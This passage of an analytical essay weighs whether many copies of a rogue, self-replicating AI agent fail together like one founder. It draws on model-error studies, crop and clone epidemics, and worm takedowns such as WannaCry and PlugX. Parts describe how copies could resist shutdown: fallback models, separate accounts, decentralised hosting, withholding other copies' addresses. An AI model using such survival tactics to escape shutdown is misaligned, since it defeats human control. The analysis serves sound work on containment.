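The post lists four ways to shut the agents down. Hosting companies can switch off the servers. Model companies can refuse to serve the agents. Banks and payment firms can cut off their money, although cryptocurrency would make this harder. Defenders can also exploit security flaws in the program that all the agents run. The post rates the difficulty of a shutdown from simple to very hard, and hardest for an agent that runs on decentralised hosting and uses an openly available model.

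If one model company refuses to serve the agents, they all lose access at once, but they can move to another company's model. Two agents with the same text files might then run on different weights. They would have the same goals and passwords but different skills and blind spots, the reverse of two copies of one model with different instructions. The text files also change easily, since an agent can add to its own memory.

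An agent whose only model has stopped responding cannot decide to switch to another, so the program around it must already contain a fallback model and a way to pay for it. Otherwise, the whole group still depends on one company.

### How alike copies and models behave

Researchers have measured how alike models are mostly by comparing what they write and what they get wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They then scored how similar pairs of answers were. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

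These figures overstate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original answers passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which suggests that copies with the same weights need not write the same things.

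Errors bear more directly on survival, because a copy that misjudges a trap or a security check may not survive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will naturally agree on right answers. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

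Kim and colleagues then simulated job markets in which every firm ranks the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share that would be left out if five or six firms chose at random. Part of the overlap is probably legitimate, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job and every competent firm would turn them down.

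#### Adding copies of one model

How much an extra copy adds depends on what the group has to achieve. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 downloadable models to estimate quantities that people can only roughly guess. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions and split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the remainder.

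The copies' average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in their errors. Combining the answers of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas copies with no common bias on each question would have reduced it by 74–79%. By a formula from survey statistics, 30 copies were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and 30 answers from different models would be equivalent to 1.65. Debate made the copies agree much more closely but left their common error in place.

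Other measurements also level off early, though less sharply. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 16 agents that answered questions by vote or debate, and the gains from adding identical agents largely stopped at about four. The study used only small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights. Nine AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), and 16 judges from five model families were equivalent to about 4.7 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

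These figures apply to averages and votes, not to survival, so 30 AI copies do not amount to 1.10 founders. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a group's vote can be wrong even when one of its members is right. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When the best model was wrong, some other model was right about five times in six.

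After allowing for a model's average error on a question, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of copies working on that question were essentially uncorrelated. In the terms of the previous section, the copies were conditionally independent. They had the same tendency to go wrong, but each answer still varied by chance.

A trap that catches one copy of a model may not catch them all, even if their weights are identical, because a small chance of failure adds up over many copies. Suppose the trap works on 99% of attempts and chance decides each attempt separately. Of a thousand copies, ten would escape on average, and the trap would catch all thousand only about once in 23,000 tries. If it worked every time, none would escape. The assumption of separate chances may not hold, since copies that receive the same input and always choose the most likely next word would have almost no independent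 randomness.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Decades before language models, software engineers encountered the mistake of assuming that different things are independent. Safety-critical systems sometimes run several programs written separately to the same specification and act on the majority result. This method, called N-version programming, relies on different programmers making different mistakes.

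Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran a million tests on them. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of multiversion programming attacked the result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about the work, which had examined only whether the versions failed independently.

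Programs can fail on the same inputs without sharing any code. If some inputs are harder than others, every program is more likely to fail on the hard ones, just as every bird is more likely to die in a dry year. Two unrelated AI systems could both fail an identity check because the check is difficult.

The idea has new users now that language models make programs easy to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, they could well share more mistakes than the versions Knight and Leveson's programmers wrote.

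### Alike in alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend. Since 2020, researchers have debated whether advanced AI systems will be similarly aligned, so that nearly all are aligned or nearly all are misaligned. The argument that they will be is mostly economic. Training a model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first advanced system can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train their own. The few that train their own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will then use the first system to help build its successors, which will tend to inherit its alignment.

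Critics accept that the systems may have similar algorithms but doubt that this makes their alignment similar. Companies fine-tune models for particular jobs by training them further on extra data, which differs from job to job. If alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, systems with a common origin could end up with different aims. Supporters answer that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and does not alter its underlying aims. The critics also recommend always stating in what respect systems are alike, which is good advice when discussing identical copies too.

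Kim and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors. This offers some support for convergence, though the study measured wrong answers rather than aims.

Even if the expectation is right, it matters more for how copies arrive than for how they end. Systems with similar aims might try to replicate in similar circumstances, and copies able to cooperate might all wait for the same favourable moment. Their attempts would then be more like one ship carrying a hundred finches than ten ships carrying ten each. After that, their survival would depend on the layers they shared. If two copies with identical aims run on unrelated machines, a power failure on one machine does not end both.

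### Five hard cases

Copies that call one company's model through one account come closest to being a single founder. Closing that account would stop all of them, so a 90% chance of closure would leave the group at most a 10% chance of establishment. Separate accounts would protect the group against the loss of any one login, but the copies would still depend on one company unless they had prepared a way to switch to another company's model.

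Copies that run downloaded weights on unrelated machines come closest to being many founders, as long as most losses are accidents. Against a deliberate countermeasure, the outcome depends on the share of copies it reaches. The machines may also be less unrelated than they look. Copies in different countries could still rent from the same hosting company, pay with the same stolen card, or have broken in through the same software flaw. If the software's maker fixed that flaw on every machine, the copies could lose many of their ways back in at once.

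Copies with the same weights but different instructions and histories fall in between. Yang and colleagues gave agents running on one model different characters, such as a careful logician or an expert mathematician. When the agents voted, eight with different characters did as well as 16 without. Four were enough if they ran on different models, and two if they also had different characters. Different instructions made copies somewhat less redundant, but different models reduced redundancy more. For survival, histories may matter more than characters. Defenders who seize a copy's files cannot get the other copies' addresses from them if it never stored any, but if it stored them all, the other copies could be lost too.

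Limited evidence suggests that a fine-tuned descendant keeps most of its parent's weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that one of Meta's Llama models and a related model that can also read images gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. That is only one pair, and the researchers compared answers to test questions, not resistance to attack. Similarly, Pinot meunier, a grape that growers have propagated from cuttings for centuries, is a close relative of Pinot noir with a mutation in one layer of its cells. It has different leaves and ripens earlier, but much of the plant is otherwise the same. A descendant model likewise falls between an identical copy and an independent founder. A search for files that exactly match the parent's weights would miss it, even though it would still have any weakness that the extra training left unchanged.

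Different models trained on similar data are more independent than copies, but not fully independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were by then known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate how similar the models are, because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster. If two models give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, even if they reached that estimate in different ways. Training on much the same public text is another plausible reason for the correlation.

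Fortuna and Bertalanič's measurements distinguish copies from different models more clearly, because both answered the same questions. The correlation between two answers was 0.91 for the same model and 0.59 for different ones. Two different models therefore offer some protection that two copies do not, particularly against an attack tailored to one set of weights, but not if both run on the same rented server.

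## How genetically uniform populations fare in nature and in experiments

According to the "one founder" argument, a countermeasure that stops one copy stops them all. Biologists can check how well a similar rule works for living things, because diseases have often struck crops, weeds and laboratory cultures whose members were nearly identical. The evidence is mixed and applies to AI only by analogy. Some uniform populations collapsed within a year or two, while others spread across whole countries.

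### Maize that shared one cell component

In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 15% of the United States maize crop. Around 85% of the crop had the same cytoplasm, the material outside the cell nucleus, although seed companies sold many hybrids with different nuclear genes. Breeders had adopted this "Texas" cytoplasm because plants that inherited it made no working pollen.

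To make hybrid seed, a company grows two varieties side by side and has to stop one of them from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off its tassels, the flowers that shed pollen. Texas cytoplasm saved this labour by making that variety male-sterile. Plants inherit cytoplasm from the seed parent, so the finished hybrids carried it as well.

The sterility and the weakness both came from a gene in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. The gene makes a protein in the mitochondrial membrane. A strain of the fungus known as race T produced a toxin that bound to this protein and opened pores in the membrane, which killed the leaf tissue. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that maize with Texas cytoplasm did badly against blight, but American tests at the time did not find the same problem. The shared weakness did little harm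 in the United States until race T became common there.

Ullstrup (1972), in *The Impacts of the Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemics of 1970–1971*, put the cost at about a billion dollars. The average American yield fell from 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970. If all the damage fell on plants with Texas cytoplasm, those plants lost only about 18% of their yield on average. Some southern fields produced nothing worth harvesting, while many fields farther north and west lost little, because the fungus needs warm, wet weather and reached them late or hardly at all. Nearly the whole crop shared the weakness, but the fungus seriously damaged only part of it, so its coverage was incomplete in the sense used for AI copies.

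Maize recovered because seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm and to removing tassels, and by 1971 the average yield was 88 bushels. In the wild, nobody replants a uniform population with a different variety.

### Three forms of skeleton weed

Skeleton weed (*Chondrilla juncea*) is a Mediterranean relative of the dandelion that became a serious pest in Australian wheat fields. It too sets seed without fertilisation. Australia had three clonal forms, distinguishable by their narrow, intermediate or broad leaves, and the narrow-leaved form was the most widespread.

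In 1971 Australian scientists released *Puccinia chondrillina*, a rust fungus from Italy, against the weed *Chondrilla juncea*. They had chosen a strain that attacked the weed's narrow-leaved form, and the wind carried its spores through most of the weed's range in the south-east within about a year. Burdon, Groves and Cullen (1981), in *The impact of biological control on the distribution and abundance of Chondrilla juncea in south-eastern Australia*, compared where the weed's three forms grew before and after the release. The narrow-leaved form had declined sharply. The intermediate and broad-leaved forms, which resisted this strain, had spread, probably helped by the loss of their main competitor. Scientists later released other strains against these two forms, with less success.

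The rule "what stops one stops all" was nearly true of the narrow-leaved form of skeleton weed, though scattered plants survived. The rule held this well because the rust strain matched that clone and spread on its own, so nobody had to find the plants. It failed for skeleton weed as a whole because the weed consisted of three clones and the rust worked on only one. Against this rust, a few plants of the other two forms protected the weed better than any number of extra narrow-leaved plants could have.

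### Whether asexual weeds are easier to control

If genetic uniformity makes populations easier to stop, biological control, the use of one living thing to suppress another, should work better against weeds that reproduce asexually. In *Biological control and the reproductive mode of weeds*, Burdon and Marshall (1981) compared past attempts and concluded that control had worked more often against asexual weeds than sexual ones. They argued that an enemy well matched to one plant of a clone is well matched to all of them, whereas a sexual population keeps producing new combinations of genes.

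Chaboudez and Sheppard's (1995) reanalysis, *Are particular weeds more amenable to biological control?*, did not confirm the rule that asexual weeds are easier to control. Paynter, Overton and colleagues (2012), in *Plant traits predict the success of weed biocontrol*, again found that asexual weeds suffered more from the enemies released against them. They also linked success to whether the weed grew in water. Some of the best-known successes were against floating water plants, many of which multiply asexually, so it is hard to separate the effect of being a clone from that of living in a dense mat on a lake.

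The dispute is about how much genetic uniformity changes the odds of controlling a weed. None of these analyses supports the claim that an enemy that works on one plant will eliminate the whole clone. A project succeeds if it makes the weed tolerable, and some of the weed usually survives.

### Bacteria and a virus

In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) exposed uniform and mixed populations of bacteria to the same virus, a comparison that a disease outbreak in a field does not provide. Many bacteria defend themselves with CRISPR, a system that stores short pieces of viral DNA called spacers. A cell uses each spacer to recognise a virus with matching DNA and cut that DNA up. A virus can get past a spacer if one letter changes in the matching stretch of its own DNA.

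The researchers isolated 48 clones of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that were immune to the virus and tended to have different spacers. They grew each clone alone and made mixtures of 6, 12, 24 and 48 clones. Each population then shared a flask with rival bacteria that instead resisted the virus through changes to the cell surface. The researchers added a billion virus particles and followed the flasks for three days.

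In the uniform populations, the virus stayed abundant in 44 of 48 flasks, and within two days it had evolved to overcome the immunity of 43 of the 48 clones. In the mixtures of 24 and 48 clones, the researchers detected no virus that could infect any of the clones, and in the 48-clone mixture the virus quickly died out every time. The mixtures outcompeted their rivals, while the uniform populations lost ground. On average, the bacteria's fitness relative to their rivals was 11 times as high in the largest mixture as in the uniform populations.

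A mixture could do better just because it is more likely to contain a clone that the virus cannot beat, which Van Houte's team called the "jackpot" effect. Five of the clones were of this kind, and three of those had several spacers against the virus. The jackpot effect did not explain the whole result, because the mixtures had a growth advantage of roughly 50% over the best of their own members grown alone. The clones also protected one another. A virus that gets past one spacer can infect only a small share of the cells in a large mixture and dies when it enters any of the others, so it rarely spreads far enough to pick up the next mutation it needs.

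When the researchers gave the virus a gene that blocks the CRISPR system, the virus persisted no matter how many clones the population contained, and it harmed the 48-clone mixture about as much as the uniform populations. The 48 clones had different spacers but shared the machinery that uses them. So whether a population counts as varied depends on which part of it is attacked.

### What the pooled studies found

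In *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019) pooled 67 results from 23 studies outside farming. They found that genetic diversity generally protected populations against microparasites, such as viruses and bacteria, but not against larger parasites.

The largest analysis, Gibson and Nguyen's *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (2020), used 2,004 results from 102 studies to compare infection, or damage from infection, in populations with more and less genetic variety.

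| Type of study | Number of studies | Result in more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | 55 | 42% to 51% less parasitism, depending on how the results are averaged |
| Experiments on other hosts | 24 | 18% less (95% interval 1% to 32%) |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | No consistent difference (correlation −0.03, interval −0.21 to 0.15) |

Gibson and Nguyen expected crops to show the largest effect. Breeders often rely on a single gene for resistance to a disease, so a whole variety tends to be either resistant or susceptible. Researchers also know how each variety responds to the disease and can choose mixtures accordingly. Outside farming, the difference was typically modest and varied widely between studies.

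For wild populations, they point to an explanation from an earlier survey of deer mice. Genetic variety may reduce disease, but parasites may also increase variety if they do best on the most common lineage, because they hold it back and rare lineages gain. A heavily infected population can then end up more diverse than a lightly infected one, which would hide the protective effect of variety in a survey taken at one moment. Skeleton weed followed this pattern, with the most common clone losing ground to the other two.

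#### Average losses and shared fates

Most of these studies compare averages, which give little information about whether members of a population tend to survive or die together. Suppose half of all genotypes are susceptible to a fatal disease and every individual is exposed. Half of the uniform populations then lose every member and half lose none, while each large mixed population loses about half of its members. The average loss is 50% in both cases, but losses vary much more among the uniform populations, as in the model where p varies between introductions.

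Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, measured that variation in 211 comparisons from 48 studies, combining the data behind the two earlier analyses but leaving out plants. Across all the comparisons, genetic diversity made no difference to how variable the outcomes were. Among hosts that reproduce asexually, however, outcomes varied about half as much, relative to their average, in diverse populations as in uniform ones. Shared fates would produce this pattern, and asexual hosts are the closest biological match to AI copies. But the finding could be a chance result, because reproduction was the only one of eight separately tested factors with a significant effect on variability.

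The analysis also found that genetic variety had a clear protective effect only against parasites that infect a single host species. For parasites with several host species, the estimated effects were in the same direction but weaker, and could have been zero. Ekroth and colleagues had found no such difference. If Paplauskas is right, genetic variety matters most against specialists, because a generalist is less likely to depend on the particular traits that vary.

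### Clones that spread

The marbled crayfish is one of the clearest cases of a genetically uniform population thriving. People first noticed it in the German aquarium trade in the mid-1990s. Every animal is female and lays unfertilised eggs that develop into copies of the mother. Gutekunst, Andriantsoa and colleagues compared the whole genomes of animals from several places and found that they belonged to a single clone, genetically the same as the oldest known aquarium stock (*Clonal genome evolution and rapid invasive spread of the marbled crayfish*, 2018). In Madagascar, where people sell the crayfish as food, its range grew about a hundredfold between 2007 and 2017.

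Several features help explain the marbled crayfish's success. One animal can start a population by itself, so each crayfish fits the strict definition of a founder. The species has three sets of chromosomes with many differences between them, so the clone avoids the harm that inbreeding does to other small populations. It also resists crayfish plague, which has killed huge numbers of native European crayfish. Identical animals share strengths as well as weaknesses, and so far no enemy has exploited a weakness of the marbled crayfish on a large scale. However, its history is only about thirty years long, and Texas cytoplasm also looked safe for years.

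Victorian gardeners planted Japanese knotweed in Britain, and it spread along rivers and railways from fragments of stem and root. Hollingsworth and Bailey (2000), in *Evidence for massive clonal growth in the invasive weed Fallopia japonica*, found no genetic differences among samples from across the country. The whole British population appears to be one female clone. In 2010 British scientists began releasing a Japanese sap-sucking insect that feeds on knotweed. It works against the plant in the laboratory but has struggled to form lasting populations outside.

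#### Missing failures

Nobody knows how many other clones arrived somewhere and died out. If someone tips a clonal crayfish into a pond and it dies, there is usually no record of it. Introductions in general often fail. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* (Vercken, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 10% of invasive weeds become established, and about 30% of planned releases in conservation and biological control. People record the failures of planned releases, but there is no comparable record for accidental introductions of clones, so we cannot tell from the successes alone whether one clone in ten establishes or one in a thousand.

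Disease records have the opposite bias, because the 1970 blight is better known than the many years in which uniform crops escaped a major epidemic. The chance that a uniform population will fail can't be estimated from a list of successful clones or a list of ruined monocultures.

### The genetic paradox of invasions

Many introduced species thrive even though small founding groups have little genetic variety and tend to inbreed, which should make it hard for them to survive in a new place. Biologists call this the genetic paradox of invasions and have proposed several explanations.

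Many invaders never lost much genetic diversity. Blakeslee, Haram and colleagues (2019), in *Founder effects and species introductions*, studied the eastern mudsnail, which probably reached the west coast of North America in oyster shipments in the early 1900s. The western snails showed little or no loss of diversity, probably because many snails arrived, perhaps on several occasions. Repeated introductions of the European green crab from different parts of its native range replenished its diversity.

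The snails may also have benefited from having fewer parasites in their new range. The researchers dissected more than 9,000 snails and found parasitic flatworms in 28% of those from the native range in the east, but in only 7% of those from the new range in the west. Nine species of these parasites infect the snail in the east, and only five had been found in the west. The four parasite species whose genes the team examined had also lost much more genetic variety than the snail had. A genetically uniform invader is safer where few of its parasites have arrived, but the risk returns if more of them do.

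Other invaders did lose genetic variety and established anyway. Brookes, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Neutral and adaptive drivers of genomic change in introduced brook trout*, examined trout in nine lakes in the Canadian Rockies that parks staff had stocked between 1941 and 1973 with fish of one common origin. Some populations showed signs of having shrunk to small numbers without regaining their lost variety, yet all were still there after an average of about 19 generations. Margaret Lake received 5,000 fish in one stocking and later held an estimated 1,720, while Cobb Lake received 49,500 over 19 stockings and held an estimated 95.

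Brookes and colleagues suggest that favourable conditions, or large or repeated releases, can be enough to overcome the barriers to colonisation. The study could only include lakes where trout survived, so it shows that a population can survive a loss of genetic variety, but not how often such a loss is fatal.

Much of the paradox does not apply to asexual invaders. A clone passes on its whole combination of genes without inbreeding, so one that happens to suit a new place will keep suiting it as long as the place stays the same. But it lacks a supply of different combinations if conditions change or a new disease appears.

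### Separating number from variety

In most introductions, larger founding groups are also more genetically varied, so field records cannot separate the effects of number and variety. Hufbauer, Rutschmann and colleagues (2013) varied the two separately in *Role of propagule pressure in colonization success*. They released whiteflies in smaller and larger groups, some inbred and some outbred, on either their usual host plant or an unfamiliar one. Larger groups produced more adults, and so did outbred groups. Only genetic background consistently affected how fast the populations reproduced, and inbreeding was more harmful in the harsher environment.

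Experiments with flour beetles found similar results over a longer period. In an early experiment, beetles established populations more often when the founding group was larger. Szűcs and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic and demographic founder effects have long-term fitness consequences for colonising populations*, then followed groups of 2 to 32 founders in an unfamiliar environment for seven generations. Outbred groups generally did better than inbred ones in establishment, growth and survival. Groups that started small lost genetic diversity and fitness but could still adapt if their founders came from a diverse population. The researchers concluded that the number of founders and their genetics had largely independent effects.

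These experiments compare inbred with outbred animals. Inbreeding makes individuals more alike, but it also exposes harmful genes that working versions had masked. Perfectly copying an AI system has no effect like the second, so the whitefly and beetle results probably overestimate what AI copies would lose by being alike.

Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed, is a better comparison. It mostly fertilises itself, so its lines are already inbred, and mixing them changes a population's genetic variety without changing how inbred each plant is. Crawford and Whitney (2010), in *Population genetic diversity influences colonization success*, found that more varied populations had more seedlings emerge, grew larger, flowered for longer and reproduced more.

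A later field test gave more mixed results. Hovick and Whitney (2019), in *Propagule pressure and genetic diversity enhance colonization by a ruderal species*, sowed 32 to 960 seeds from one, four or eight genotypes in plots of a quarter of a square metre and followed the plots for three generations. Populations that started with more seeds were more likely to persist. Genetic diversity also helped persistence slightly where there was less competition, and the benefit was clearest on poor soil. But mixtures did worse than predicted from how each genotype did alone, and abundance fell more steeply in more diverse plots, largely because one genotype did exceptionally well in the least diverse plots. A population made up entirely of one genotype can outperform a mixture if that genotype is much better suited to the site than the others.

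In *Effects of genotypic and phenotypic variation on establishment are important for conservation, invasion, and infection biology*, Forsman (2014) summarised 18 experiments and found that more varied founding groups established more successfully in both plants and animals. The effect was stronger in the wild than in the laboratory, where conditions change less, so experiments in stable surroundings may understate the disadvantage of uniformity.

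### Strains with different extinction rates

The study of failed introductions by Vercken and colleagues also includes the most direct measurement of how much populations of one type succeed or fail together. The researchers used three strains of *Trichogramma chilonis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs inside moth eggs. The strains descended from wasps caught in Taiwan, Réunion and Vietnam. The researchers started 108 populations with 1 to 20 mated females each, gave each population either two or ten patches of moth eggs per generation, and followed them for five generations.

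Only 5% of the Réunion wasp populations went extinct, compared with 40% to 60% of those from Taiwan and Vietnam. The number of founders mattered only where moth eggs were scarce. Under those conditions, populations started by five or fewer females died out much more often. Most extinctions came in the third generation or later, after the populations had grown as large as their food supply allowed. The researchers found no sign of harm from inbreeding in any strain. They suggested that the Réunion wasps may have been better suited to the laboratory from the start.

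The wasp results give a rough estimate of how much sharing a strain raises the risk that every population dies out. Suppose the three extinction rates are 5%, 40% and 60%, which simplifies the reported range. A population from a randomly picked strain has a 35% chance of extinction. The chance that ten populations all die out is about 0.2% if they share one randomly picked strain, and about 0.003% if the strain is picked separately for each. By this measure, ten populations of one strain are equivalent to about six independent ones. Extinctions of two populations of the same strain have a correlation of about 0.23.

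A population's strain therefore strongly affected its chance of survival but did not determine it. About half of the populations from the two weaker strains survived, in the same laboratory and on the same food as those that died. These wasps reproduce sexually, so members of a strain were not identical, and the fates of true clones could be more strongly linked. A strain's advantage also depended on the test. In a second experiment, which started each population from one female and one male, the Taiwan strain was the least likely to fail at the start and the Réunion strain grew most slowly at first.

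### What carries over to software

Like hybrid maize, the fine-tuned descendants of one AI model can differ in many ways and still keep the same flaw. Copies that run different models from one flawed program would be like the 48 bacterial clones that all relied on the same immune machinery.

In a mixture of bacteria, cells that a virus cannot infect shield the others because the virus dies inside them. Copied AI models have no equivalent protection, since a countermeasure against one model does not usually get weaker when it fails on another. Mixing several models would therefore protect an AI population mainly through the jackpot effect, the chance that one of them withstands whatever defenders try.

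A fungus that can infect the most common crop has the most food, so natural selection tends to favour strains that attack common hosts, and being rare gives a host some protection. Human defenders, unlike pathogens, can choose their targets. They might start with the most common AI model, because one countermeasure would then work on the most copies, but they could also go after a rare model that was unusually dangerous or easy to disable. Biological control combines human choice with natural spread. Australian scientists picked the strain of rust that attacked the most common form of skeleton weed, and the rust then spread on its own.

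The analogy overstates defenders' chances most at that last step, because the rust spread to plants that nobody knew about, and few countermeasures would reach unknown AI copies. But a pathogen tends to die back as its hosts become scarce, which often lets the last few survive. People can keep going when few copies are left, although those could take the most work to find.

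## One countermeasure against identical software and AI

Computer worms are a closer comparison to identical AI copies than crops or crayfish are. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, and its copies are usually byte-for-byte identical. Security researchers have fought worms for more than thirty years, so there is a record of what one countermeasure can do against many identical programs.

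The "one founder" argument holds only if a countermeasure works on every copy, which depends on a shared weakness, and also reaches every copy. A countermeasure that always works but reaches only 90% of copies leaves the other 10% running.

### The web address that stopped WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. It got in through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

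Each copy first tried to contact the same long, meaningless web address, which nobody had registered, and shut down if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher studying the worm, noticed the address that afternoon and registered it for about $11, without knowing what effect this would have. From then on, new copies that could reach the address stopped before encrypting anything. The worm's creators probably added the check to hinder analysis. Researchers often run malicious programs in closed test systems that answer every request, so a reply from an unregistered address would have revealed such a system.

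Registering the address came closer than almost any other single action to stopping a whole population of software. Every copy had the same check and contacted the address by itself, so nobody had to find the copies. But a copy on a network with no direct connection to the internet got no reply and carried on. Copies that did get a reply stopped acting but stayed on their computers. In December 2018 the security company Kryptos Logic, which looked after the address, counted more than 17 million contacts in a week from about 630,000 internet addresses. This only roughly indicates the number of infected computers, since several can share one internet address and one can use several in a week. These copies would stay inactive only while the web address was online, and in the first weeks attackers tried to knock it offline with floods of traffic.

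New versions appeared within days. One checked a different address, which another researcher registered. In another, the check no longer worked, but the file was also damaged and couldn't encrypt anything. Two years later, the security company Sophos reported in *WannaCry Aftershock* (2019) that it had found more than 12,000 variants. It examined about 2,700, which made up nearly all the attacks it was seeing, and every one got past the address check. In a month when Sophos's products blocked 4.3 million attacks, the original file turned up 40 times.

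As with skeleton weed, the countermeasure suppressed the common form and allowed forms it did not affect to spread. The weed already had other forms, whereas the worm had only one until people edited its program. The new variants lacked the address check but entered computers the same way, so Microsoft's fix still worked against them. A population can therefore escape one countermeasure and remain fully exposed to another.

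### PlugX and its delete command

PlugX is a program that lets hackers remotely control other people's computers. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group to develop one version of it. That version spread through USB drives, and its copies received commands from a single internet address, which the hackers eventually abandoned. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted that address every day, and about 2.5 million contacted it over six months.

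PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself. French investigators and Sekoia worked out how to use the command, and the FBI tested it to make sure it removed nothing else. Between August 2024 and January 2025, under nine court warrants, the FBI sent the command to infected machines in the United States. The Justice Department then announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

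The command probably would have worked on nearly every copy that contacted the address. But the American warrants covered only American machines, and other countries had to decide separately whether to take part. The command also couldn't reach computers that were offline or infected USB drives that were unplugged, and those drives could reinfect computers the FBI had just cleaned. Sekoia had described a method that would also clean connected drives, but it required running new code on strangers' computers and altering their drives, which carried more risk of damage and more legal difficulty.

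Every copy of PlugX and of WannaCry contacted an address that someone else could take over. In the terms used earlier for AI copies, they were connected as well as alike. Without such a link, defenders have to find each copy themselves or rely on the owners of the machines.

### Six years of Conficker

Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, and it infected millions of computers. Each copy calculated a new list of 250 web addresses every day, or 50,000 in a later version, and checked them for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, so the worm's operators could no longer send it instructions and eventually abandoned it.

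In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten used records of infected machines contacting the captured addresses to compare clean-up in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after the coalition captured the addresses. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, the old system on many of the infected machines. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect. General differences between countries, such as how many people used unlicensed software, explained much more.

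A shared weakness was of little use against Conficker, even though free tools could remove the worm and the fix for the flaw was older than the worm itself. Most people who could have used them had no reason to, because the worm did little obvious harm to their computers and many owners didn't know it was there. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers also thought a worm without operators was too minor to deal with. This neglect was harmful because some of the same machines carried another program that criminals were actively using.

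People would put far more effort into removing a dangerous population of a million AI copies than they did with Conficker, so the six-year figure is a poor forecast for AI. Conficker does show that a population with no intelligence and no one in charge can persist for years on unmaintained machines. The worm did not change in that time, and every copy was as easy to remove at the end as at the beginning.

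### The dispute over software monoculture

In 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, which warned about software monoculture, the use of one program on most of the world's computers. More than 90% of personal computers then ran Microsoft operating systems. *CyberInsecurity* argued that a flaw common to all of them would let one attack spread unchecked from machine to machine. It called on governments to reduce the dependence, for instance by keeping any one operating system below half of the machines in a critical industry.

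They had a recent example in the Slammer worm, which attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software in January 2003. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within about ten minutes.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider answered in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the warning was too simple. They argued that uniformity helps against attacks that exploit mistakes in how people set up a system, since an organisation can work out one safe set-up and apply it everywhere. Uniformity is dangerous when attacks exploit flaws in the program itself, but they thought automated diversity could deal with much of that danger at little cost. For example, each computer can load the same program into memory in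 a different, random arrangement, so that an attack written for one arrangement merely crashes the program on another. Attackers would then turn to exploiting trust, for instance by misusing a legitimate login, which neither uniformity nor diversity does much to prevent.

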